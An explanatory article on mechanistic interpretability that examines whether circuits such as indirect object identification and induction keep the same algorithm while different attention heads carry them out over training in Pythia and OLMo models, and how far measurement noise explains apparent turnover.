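# Whether an algorithm persists when different attention heads carry it out during training

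## Attention heads, circuits and the difference between an algorithm and its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In transformers, the networks behind most current language models, the parts researchers name most often are attention heads, which copy information from some positions in a text to others. A typical finding is that head 9 in layer 9 of a certain model copies a person's name to the position where the model uses it. Researchers usually make such a finding in one finished model. But a head that performs a step at one point in training may not perform it at another, and developers may train a finished model further. When the heads change, does the computation change too, or does the model carry out the same steps with different parts?

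For the simple tasks that researchers have followed so far, in models of up to a few billion parameters, the steps of the algorithm seem to stay mostly the same while the heads that carry them out change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) first made this claim in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, after tracking four tasks through the training of the open Pythia models. Later work gives strong evidence that the heads change. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet") in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They found that two heads controlled it early in training and a third controlled it later, with little change in accuracy. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied induction (continuing a repeated pattern)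 in three models of the one-billion-parameter class. Of the heads that performed induction either when it first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third did so at both points. There is less evidence that the algorithm stays the same, because Tigges and colleagues checked it step by step on only one of their four tasks, and whether two computations count as the same depends partly on how finely they are described.

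### The residual stream and what a head does

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text it holds a vector, a list of numbers (hundreds in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at what comes next.

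A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two parts. The query-key part determines where the head looks. It compares a query vector, computed from the current position, with a key vector from that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into attention weights that add up to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies from wherever it looks. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

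$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, which depends on the head's query and key matrices, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ are its value and output matrices. Because the two parts have separate weights, training can alter one and leave the other alone: a head could keep looking at the same earlier name and start copying something different about it. ("Looking" and "copying" are the field's shorthand for these matrix products.)

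Heads in the same layer do not interact with one another. Each adds its own vector to the residual stream, and a later component reads only the sum, which does not identify which head wrote what. The component responds to a direction in that sum, so in principle any head that writes the right content in that direction can serve the same function.

Researchers label heads by layer and number. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, L9 H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

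### Circuits, ablation and path patching

Most behaviours need several heads working in sequence. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on some task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard worked example, an analysis of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

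The simplest way to test whether a head matters is ablation, which means removing its contribution and measuring the change in the logit difference. The crudest version, setting the head's output to zero, gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced the output with its mean over reference prompts. These prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer. The mean over these prompts still carries the information that there is a name at this position, but not which name it is or whether it occurred before.

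Ablation shows that a head matters but not which other components depend on it. Path patching measures a single connection, from a sender (one head) to a receiver (such as the queries of a later head), using two prompts. In this example, the original prompt is the one about John and Mary, and the altered prompt is "When Alice and Robert went to the store, Susan gave a drink to".

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
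2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its saved output for the original prompt, except the sender, which gets its saved output from the altered prompt. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. During that run, record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the recorded value placed in the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

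Step 2 isolates the connection by holding all the other heads fixed, so the altered information can't reach the receiver through a third head. A fall in the logit difference therefore measures what the sender contributes to the receiver directly or through the MLPs between them.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as receiver, three heads, L9 H6, L9 H9 and L10 H0, produced a large fall. With the queries of those three heads as receiver, they found four more heads in layers 7 and 8. With the values of those four as receiver, they found a further group in earlier layers. Taken in order from the earliest layer to the output, the heads carry out a short algorithm.

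At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the final "to", other heads read that signal and pass it into the queries of a last group of heads, which lowers that group's attention to "John". The last group, also at "to", attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Described without mentioning heads, the algorithm is to find the duplicated name, suppress attention to it, and copy the other name.

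The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | L0 H1, L0 H10, L3 H0 | at the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token | L2 H2, L4 H11 | mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | L5 H5, L5 H8, L5 H9, L6 H9 | at the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | L7 H3, L7 H9, L8 H6, L8 H10 | at "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
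| Name mover | L9 H6, L9 H9, L10 H0 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | L10 H7, L11 H10 | at "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | copy a name mainly when the name movers are ablated |

Several experiments support these roles. When the researchers passed a name through only the output-value part of a name mover, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated the two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads' signal, the repeated name's identity and its position. Reversing the position alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Reversing the identity alone lowered it to 1.77. The S-inhibition heads therefore suppress attention to the duplicated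 name largely by using its position.

The circuit is a good but incomplete account of the whole computation. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it was ablated. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the results. For most choices of heads, the removal affected both equally, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the full model's original logit difference. The description of the main route looks sound to me only in the sense that matters for prediction, which can be checked directly.

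If the model relies on finding a duplicate, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of the two names and the part where John hands something over. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit, but the prediction follows from the algorithm alone and would be the same whichever heads carried it out.

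### The induction algorithm

Induction is simpler, and researchers have followed it through training more often. Given a text in which token A was followed by token B, and in which A has just appeared again, the model predicts B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two steps, which two heads in different layers carry out:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now carries the information "the token before me was A".
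2. At the second A, an induction head searches for a position that carries this information about A. It finds B, attends to it and raises B's logit.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second step needs the result of the first. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is an algorithm rather than a stored table of common word pairs.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition doesn't depend on the head's layer or its number within the layer, so a researcher can apply the same test at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in training) and list the heads that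 pass. But heads meet these conditions to varying degrees, so the length of the list depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

### Behaviour, algorithm and heads

A model's behaviour, its algorithm and the heads that carry it out can each change without the others changing. Suppose a test contains only IOI prompts in which the subject comes first, as John does in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model that always copied the second name would score perfectly without detecting that a name was repeated. It would behave like GPT-2 small on this test but use a different algorithm, and only prompts with the first two names swapped would reveal the difference. Wang and colleagues' prompts include both orders. Steady accuracy during training therefore does not establish that the algorithm has stayed the same.

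A list of important heads is not enough to determine whether an algorithm has persisted. If L9 H9 stopped copying names and L10 H1 started, the list would change but the algorithm's three steps would stay the same. Conversely, the same heads can serve a different purpose. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the induction heads supply a pointer to where "John" first appeared, whereas on a plain repeated sequence they raise the logit of the next token.

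To test whether the algorithm persists, a researcher has to sort the heads by function at each checkpoint, regardless of their labels, and then use path patching to check whether the groups still feed into one another in the same order.

### What a head's label means

A label such as L9 H6 is useful within one training run but close to meaningless between runs. As described above, an attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Li and Shen (2026) write in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that a layer computes the same function if head 3 and head 7 exchange their query, key, value and output matrices. Which head gets which number depends on the random weights at the start of training, so two runs of the same design could produce identical computations with no label in common. The layer number is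 less arbitrary because layers run in a fixed order and a head can use only what earlier layers have written.

Researchers have to match heads across separately trained models before they can compare them. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matches heads by correlating their activations and choosing the pairing that fits best. Li and Shen compare the product of the query and key weight matrices and the product of the value and output weight matrices, because the individual matrices are arbitrary. A change to the query matrix, for example, can cancel out a change to the key matrix and leave the attention pattern the same.

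Heads keep their labels within a run because each training step makes a small change to their weights in place. L9 H6 at one checkpoint is the same block of weights as at the last, some updates later. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) shows how much the similarity of attention weights between related models depends on matching heads by label. Between base models and versions of them that had gone through further training, the cosine similarity of the attention weights (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.999 to 1.000. After a random exchange of heads that left the model's function intact, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.15. Those weights moved very little in further training, but over a full training run a head may end up far from where it began. Its label then still marks a continuous history, though the weights need not be similar.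 So if the name-copying head is L4 H6 at one checkpoint and another head later in the same run, the function has moved, and the change is not an artefact of numbering.

The usual measure of how far a set of heads has changed is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. Suppose four heads perform some function early in training (L3 H1, L5 H2, L7 H4 and L8 H0) and three perform it at the end (L5 H2, L7 H4 and L9 H3). The sets share two of five distinct heads, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The overlap expected by chance is much lower, since two sets of four heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would share any head only about one time in nine.

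Overlap can be low even when no heads dropped out. If two heads perform a function early in training, and the same two plus four others perform it later, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. OLMo 1B, one of the three models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, reached 0.33 this way, by only gaining heads.

### The Pythia models

To follow heads through training, researchers need a model whose developers saved and published its intermediate states. Much of the work on this subject uses Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for such studies and described in *Pythia* (2023). Tigges and colleagues used models from the suite ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model in the suite was trained on the same data in the same order, so neither the data nor its order explains a difference between a small model and a large one.

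Each model has 154 checkpoints. Eleven are from the start of training, at step 0 and then at every power of two from 1 to 512. The other 143 come every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the full run covers about 300 billion. That is just under one pass through the Pile, the text the models were trained on, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026).

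The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints makes them more useful for studying whether heads keep their functions than how heads first acquire them. After step 1,000, neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the ability to use earlier context, which they link to induction heads, developed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A Pythia model has only one checkpoint in that window, at step 2,000, but more than 140 after it.

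## How heads gain and lose functions during training

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on their four tasks in seven Pythia models, but looked for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion parameters because of the computation required. For each task, they wrote ordinary prompts and altered versions that differ in one detail and push the model towards another answer.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Altered prompt | Prompts |
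|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | the second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "Paul" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | "1732" becomes "1701" | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "keys" becomes "key" | 200 |

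They measured performance on IOI and the pronoun task by the logit difference. The other two tasks have several right answers, so for those they used a difference in probability. In the greater-than example, this is the total probability of the endings 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32.

Once a model had learned a task, its performance had only minor dips, with one exception. The 70-million-parameter model, the weakest of the seven, became markedly worse at subject-verb agreement. The heads that carried out the tasks changed much more than performance did.

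### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

Path patching needs separate model runs for each edge (a connection from one component's output to a later component's input), so it is too slow to search whole models at many checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the importance of all edges from a fixed number of runs.

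Suppose a head's output is $a_u$ on the ordinary prompt and $a'_u$ on the altered one. Sending $a'_u$ along a single edge would change the model's performance by some amount. Plain edge attribution patching predicts that amount from a gradient, the slope of the performance measure with respect to the input of the receiving component, which it multiplies by the difference $a'_u - a_u$. But a slope is accurate only for small changes, and replacing one name with another is a large change. If performance happens to be flat around the ordinary prompt, the slope there is close to zero even when the full replacement would matter a great deal. EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the slope over $m$ points on the straight line between the two prompts:

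$$S(u \to v) \approx (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $u$ is the sender, $v$ the receiver, $L$ the performance measure, and $z$ and $z'$ the model's input vectors for the ordinary and altered prompts.

Tigges and colleagues then ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance while every other edge carried activations from the altered prompt. They searched circuits of up to 5% of the model's edges. Circuits from very early checkpoints generally mean little, since the model can't yet do the task.

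### Scores for four functions

To find out which function each head in a circuit performs, Tigges and colleagues applied scores from earlier work at every checkpoint.

The copy score for name movers measures how often a name is among the top five predictions after passing through only the head's output-value part. Wang and colleagues used this test in GPT-2 small.

Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". A head's succession score is the share of items in a set of numbers, days and months for which the head raises the correct successor's logit more than any other item's.

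The induction score measures prefix matching, as the average attention to the right token on a repeated sequence.

Copy suppression heads lower the logit of a word that has already occurred and that the model is about to predict again. In "All's fair in love and", for instance, such a head would lower "love". To score this function, researchers strip a head of everything except copy suppression and measure how much of its effect survives on ordinary web text:

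$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

$D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions when the head's whole output is replaced with its mean. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the change when only the head's copy suppression is preserved. A score of 1 means copy suppression accounts for everything the head does, and a score of 0 means preserving it is no better than removing the head.

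The copy, succession and induction scores measure different parts of a head. The copy and succession scores do not depend on attention, so a high copy score means a head would copy a name if it attended to one. The induction score does not depend on what the head copies. A head's scores can therefore rise or fall without any change in its contribution to a task.

### Three heads in Pythia-160m

The clearest cases come from Pythia-160m. Head L4 H6 acquired a high copy score after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly lost it at about 30 billion. By this measure, it was a name mover for less than a tenth of the run, or roughly a dozen checkpoints. L5 H9, the model's main successor head, lost its succession score towards the end of training, just as the score of L11 H0 rose. Performance on IOI and greater-than stayed roughly level throughout. Earlier studies that covered at most 50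 million tokens found that components stayed constant once they formed, but such short training runs may end before these changes begin.

L4 H6 still had a role at the end of training, as one of three induction heads in the circuit that Tigges and colleagues drew for that point. It may have changed from a name mover into an induction head. But induction heads also copy tokens, so it may have had an induction head's attention pattern all along and lost only its tendency to write names directly to the output. The copy score can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't measure where the head attends.

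L5 H9 and L11 H0 may not have had the same function in the greater-than circuit, even though they share a score and the timing suggests that one replaced the other. L11 H0 is in the last layer of a 12-layer model, and Pythia models compute a layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no later attention head or MLP can use its output. Six layers follow L5 H9, and if any of them relied on its output, L11 H0 could not have replaced that part of its function.

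Even with these doubts, the changes in the copy and succession scores probably reflect real changes in the heads. Both scores come almost entirely from a head's own weights and don't rely on an estimate of its importance to a task, so there is little room for sampling error. The copy-suppression evidence is weaker. The plotted scores for Pythia-160m reach only about 0.006, while Tigges and colleagues elsewhere require more than 10% to count a head as a copy suppression head. Unless the two numbers are on different scales, none of the plotted heads would qualify.

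In the other Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues summed each score over all the heads in a circuit. The total succession score eventually fell, but performance on the greater-than task did not. They suggest that fewer heads may have been performing succession by then, each with a larger effect on the output.

### Overlap and size of the circuits

To measure how much of a circuit changes overall, Tigges and colleagues computed the Jaccard overlap between the components in the circuit at each checkpoint and those in earlier circuits, then smoothed the result. They describe the smoothing as an exponentially weighted average over all previous checkpoints, with older values given less weight, but their printed formula, $\hat{x}_t = 0.5x_{t-1} + 0.5x_t$, averages only the latest two values. An exponential average would use the previous smoothed value, $\hat{x}_{t-1}$, in place of $x_{t-1}$. The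 printed formula is probably a typo, but the height of the published curves depends on which version they computed.

Larger models had higher overlap and fewer sharp drops, while the curves for the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile. Some of this difference arises because larger models need larger circuits, so replacing a single component changes the overlap less. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 lowers the overlap from 1 to 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a circuit of 100 lowers it only to 0.98.

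Large changes could still happen late in training, most visibly in the pronoun circuit. But the overlap sets include MLPs as well as heads, and Tigges and colleagues describe the pronoun and agreement tasks as depending mainly on MLPs. The curves for those two tasks are therefore a poor guide to turnover, meaning change over training in which heads perform a given function.

Tigges and colleagues compared the circuit at each checkpoint with the final one. The overlap fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint but rose over training. It rose much more smoothly when they compared edges instead, weighting each by its importance. This suggests that many of the short-term changes involve minor edges, while the most important edges change slowly.

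Averaged over checkpoints, circuits had more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. These figures appear to rest on only five models, and with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the greater-than correlation does. Tigges and colleagues interpret the trend to mean that more heads do the same job in a larger model, and that individual heads need not be more specialised. Within a single model, circuit size sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated widely, with no pattern by model or task.

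### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

Turnover is even higher in a larger model, though the measure used exaggerates it. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied how OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. The study used 160 facts of ten kinds and compared the final model, trained on 2,731 billion tokens, with 40 checkpoints from between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens.

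The study used information flow routes because EAP-IG would have required too much compute at this scale. This method starts at the output and works backwards through the model, keeping only the components whose contribution to the next step exceeds a threshold. It takes little compute because it needs no altered prompt and no ablation. It measures how much each component contributes to a sum, but does not test what would happen if that component were removed.

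Hakimi and colleagues then sorted the heads by how widely they contributed:

- A general head is in the route for more than 10% of the tokens in the test sentences, on average.
- An entity head passes the 10% mark only when the average covers just the subject and the answer, such as "Canada" and "Ottawa".
- A relation-answer head passes it only for the answers to one kind of fact, such as capitals.
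- An answer-specific head passes it only for the answer to an individual fact.
- All other heads count as deactivated.

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 over training. From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of general heads kept their role, compared with 48% of answer-specific heads. Another 29% of the answer-specific heads became deactivated, and 21% became relation-answer heads. The overlap between the answer-specific heads of the last intermediate checkpoint and those of the final model was 0.2, but nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two, so the low overlap does not show that the set changed quickly.

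The definitions make the answer-specific role unstable. Each kind of fact has between 12 and 20 examples. If the answers are single tokens, a head in the route for one of 15 capitals scores 7% on capitals as a whole, which is below the 10% threshold, so it counts as answer-specific. If it joins the route for a second capital, it scores 13% and becomes a relation-answer head. If it instead drops out of the first route and is in no other, it counts as deactivated. Whether a head is in a route depends on a further threshold. Hakimi and colleagues report that moving the 10% threshold within a reasonable range left the overall trends intact, but with any threshold near 10%, a single fact could still change a head's role.

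Their figures also suggest that many of the changes were temporary. Over a typical interval of about 21 billion tokens, roughly half of the heads (48%) kept the role. The last two points were some ninety times as far apart, and their answer-specific sets had an overlap of 0.2, which means that about a third of the heads were in both if the sets were of similar size. Steady replacement at the shorter-term rate would have left few of the original heads in place. The comparison is rough, because the 48% is an average over a long stretch of training in which the sets were growing, and turnover may have slowed later. Still, it is consistent with heads near a threshold crossing it repeatedly. When a head drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next, its function has not moved to another head.

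The MLPs in OLMo-7B changed role less often than its attention heads. Hakimi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they set the threshold for MLPs at 90% and treated each layer's thousands of neurons as one unit.

### How much of the turnover is measurement noise?

Thresholds affect other studies too. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* screened heads for induction at ten checkpoints in each model, and a head whose score fluctuated around the cut-off could seem to lose and regain the function. Circuits found with EAP-IG have the further problem that the scores used for ranking are estimates.

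Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these circuits vary when the model stays the same. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a Meta model with a billion parameters, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. For each, they made 100 new sets of prompts by bootstrapping, or drawing from the original set at random with replacement, and reran the whole search on every set. The average pairwise overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. With fresh prompts of the same type, or paraphrased ones, it was about 0.8.

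Part of the variation is in the models themselves. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also computed the effect of each edge exactly, by making the replacement, and found that it varied considerably between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With the estimates from plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then keeps or drops each edge based on these noisy averages, so a small shift in a score near the cut-off adds or removes an edge.

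If a fixed model can yield an overlap of 0.561, a similar overlap between two checkpoints would not be evidence of turnover. But the noise in Tigges and colleagues' curves, which they did not measure, is probably lower than this figure implies. The figure is for edges, while their main curves compare components, and a head stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. The bootstrapped circuits also matched the models poorly, giving a different output on 44% of prompts on average, whereas Tigges and colleagues required circuits to reach 80% of the model's performance. Finally, they seem to have used the same prompts at every checkpoint, in which case some of the sampling error would affect neighbouring checkpoints alike and cancel out.

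The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and what it substituted for the original activations produced a greater-than circuit that overlapped only 0.086 with the reference circuit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already found a similar effect for heads on greater-than in GPT-2 small. Adding random noise to the prompt picked out mostly different heads than replacing its tokens did, and only L7 H10 and L9 H1 stood out under both methods. Readers could mistake such differences for turnover when they compare studies that used different methods, but not within a study that keeps its method fixed.

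The choice of performance measure can also create apparent turnover. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) compares two ways of judging a patch in OLMo-3-7B on arithmetic and mathematics problems. Greedy patching tests whether the patch restores the model's top answer, and distributional patching measures how far it shifts the probabilities of all answers. The two methods agree on most components, but patching some heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, restores the top answer while barely changing the probabilities. This could happen when two answers are nearly tied, for example at probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, because a tiny change would reverse their order.

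Ghost heads were most common when the training objective changed and became rarer within each phase. This pattern recurred in three model families, although the final stage, reinforcement learning, did not bring ghost heads back. To a researcher who used only the greedy measure, heads would appear to join the circuit at a change of phase and leave afterwards, even though their effect on the probabilities was close to zero throughout. Tigges and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because logit and probability differences are continuous, so a near tie appears as a small difference.

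However, noise can't explain everything in their data. Once the model could do the task, its circuit's overlap with the final circuit rose over training. If only the estimates had varied, the overlap should have been about as high early on as later. Changes in circuit size may explain some of the rise, but together with the changes in the heads' own scores, it suggests that the set of heads in the circuit really did change slowly, alongside faster fluctuations whose cause is uncertain.

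### Separating turnover from noise

The most direct way to check a circuit's stability is to estimate it many times at the same checkpoint. Méloux and colleagues recommend using at least 100 bootstrapped sets of prompts and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. In a study of training, the overlap within a checkpoint is also the baseline for the overlap between checkpoints. If circuits from two checkpoints overlap by 0.5 and repeated estimates at each checkpoint overlap by 0.55, there is little sign of turnover. If the repeated estimates instead overlap by 0.9, most of the difference between the checkpoints is real. Using the same resampled prompts at both checkpoints would make the comparison more precise.

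Repeated estimates also help show whether a single head has left the circuit. If a head appears in 97 of 100 estimated circuits at one checkpoint and in 4 of 100 at a later one, it has almost certainly left. A drop from 55 to 45 is not clear evidence of change, though a single estimate at each checkpoint could easily include the head the first time and omit it the second. Méloux and colleagues add that measures that weight edges by importance might reveal a stable core surrounded by edges that change. The smoother weighted curves for Pythia roughly fit this pattern.

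Resampling can establish that a change in the estimates is reliable, but a causal test at both checkpoints is needed to establish that the model depended on one head before and depends on another now. For the successor heads in Pythia-160m, a researcher would ablate L5 H9 and L11 H0 separately, before and after the exchange, and measure greater-than performance each time. If the function moved, ablating L5 H9 should reduce performance more before the exchange, and ablating L11 H0 should reduce it more afterward.

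An ablation test needs a control, because removing almost any head does some harm. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose heads by their attention patterns on four tasks, including IOI and greater-than. Xu then compared the effect of ablating these heads with that of ablating matched random heads, using ten random draws for each task and model. The procedure worked in all three models, each in the one-billion-parameter class, but the circuit it identified in one model did not carry over to the others. A head's score can therefore help researchers decide whether to test it, but it can't replace the test. IOI was the only task for which Tigges and colleagues combined scores with path patching at successive checkpoints of the Pythia models.

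## A test of whether the algorithm stays the same

Researchers already understood the IOI circuit in more detail than the circuits for the other three tasks, so Tigges and colleagues used IOI to test whether the algorithm itself stays the same. They worked out how Pythia-160m solves the task at the end of training, defined three ratios based on the steps, and computed them at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. If some other kind of head had carried out much of the task earlier in training, at least one ratio should have been lower then.

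### The circuit at the end of training

Tracing the circuit backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, gave much the same sequence: induction heads, then S-inhibition heads, then name movers.

In GPT-2 small, the copy suppression heads hurt performance on IOI because they lower the score of the right name, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of "John". Tigges and colleagues think they can help because the model already gives both names high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads then lower the score of whichever name has occurred more often. Pythia therefore has two routes to the answer. The name movers raise the score of "Mary" using the signal from the S-inhibition heads, and the copy suppression heads lower the score of "John" without using that signal.

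### The three ratios

Each ratio takes one step of the circuit and gives the share of the heads' total effect on that step that comes from heads of the expected type:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in H} |e_h|}$$

Here $e_h$ is the change in the logit difference when path patching alters what head $h$ sends to the receiver. $H$ is the set of all heads that can affect the receiver, and $K$ is the subset that passes the test for the expected type at that checkpoint. Taking absolute values stops heads with opposite effects from cancelling.

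- The output ratio has the logits as its receiver. A head counts if it has a copy score above 10%, which makes it a name mover, or a copy suppression score above 10%.
- The steering ratio has the name movers as its receiver, and the heads that count are S-inhibition heads. To qualify, a head must pass an ablation test that removes the information about position from its output and keeps the information about which name it was. This must lower the logit difference, reduce the name movers' attention to "Mary" and increase their attention to "John".
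- The detection ratio has the S-inhibition heads as its receiver. A head counts if its induction score or its duplicate-token score is above average. The duplicate-token score is the average attention from a token to its own earlier occurrence. The researchers also inspected the attention patterns of these heads by hand.

The paper's two descriptions of the output ratio don't quite agree. The main text includes only heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference, but the appendix also lists negative name movers among the classes, and ablating one of those raises the logit difference. If negative name movers count, the output ratio includes heads that work against the right answer, and because it uses absolute values, those heads increase the ratio.

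### A worked example

Suppose path patching to the logits gives the following effects at three checkpoints. The numbers are invented, and each is the size of the change in the logit difference.

| Head | Early checkpoint | Later, if D becomes a name mover | Later, if D is of an unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, name mover | 0.1, unclassified | 0.1, unclassified |
| B | 0.6, name mover | 0.6, name mover | 0.6, name mover |
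| C | 0.4, copy suppression | 0.4, copy suppression | 0.4, copy suppression |
| D | 0.1, unclassified | 1.0, name mover | 1.0, unclassified |
| All others | 0.4, unclassified | 0.4, unclassified | 0.4, unclassified |
| Output ratio | 2.0/2.5 = 80% | 2.0/2.5 = 80% | 1.0/2.5 = 40% |

In both later columns, head D has taken over from head A, with identical effects on the logits. The output ratio stays at 80% if D passes the copying test and falls to 40% if it doesn't.

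This is why Tigges and colleagues had to reclassify the heads at every checkpoint. If they had kept the early list of A, B and C, the ratio would have fallen to 44% in both cases, and they could not have distinguished a change of heads from a change of algorithm. But reclassifying the heads makes the result depend heavily on the tests for each type. If those tests are too easy to pass, almost any head that takes over will count as the expected type.

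### Results in Pythia

The researchers began measuring each model once every type of head had appeared in its circuit. From then on, they used every checkpoint of Pythia-160m and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million-parameter model, which did not learn the task.

All three ratios stayed roughly level in every model, without shifting sharply when heads gained or lost their functions. The output ratio was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%.

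If the classes are sound, these results rule out a complete change of method during the period tested. The output ratio stayed above 70%, so heads of unknown type always accounted for less than 30% of the heads' direct effect on the answer. The test could also have detected a mechanism that mattered only in the middle of training. Because the classes come from the final circuit, the heads behind such a mechanism would have been unclassified, and the ratio would have dipped. Steady accuracy alone would not have ruled out either change, because accuracy can hold steady while the method changes.

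In the best-known change among Pythia-160m's name movers, L4 H6 lost its copy score at about 30 billion tokens, which should fall within the tested period. The output ratio held, which is consistent with other name movers making up for the loss. The strength of this evidence depends on how large L4 H6's direct effect was before the change, which the copy score doesn't measure. If the effect was small, the ratio would have held whatever happened to the algorithm. The exchange of successor heads in the same model isn't relevant here because those heads are part of the greater-than task.

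### How easy are the tests to pass?

The 10% threshold for name movers looks low, given that GPT-2 small's name movers all had copy scores above 95%. If the average head in Pythia scored, say, 15%, an ordinary head would pass. The output ratio would then mainly show that a few heads produce most of the direct effect, and would show much less about how they produce it. But Tigges and colleagues report that their thresholds picked out a small set of heads, and the name movers they plotted had very high copy scores when IOI first appeared. So the low threshold may have made little difference, though the ratio alone can't confirm that.

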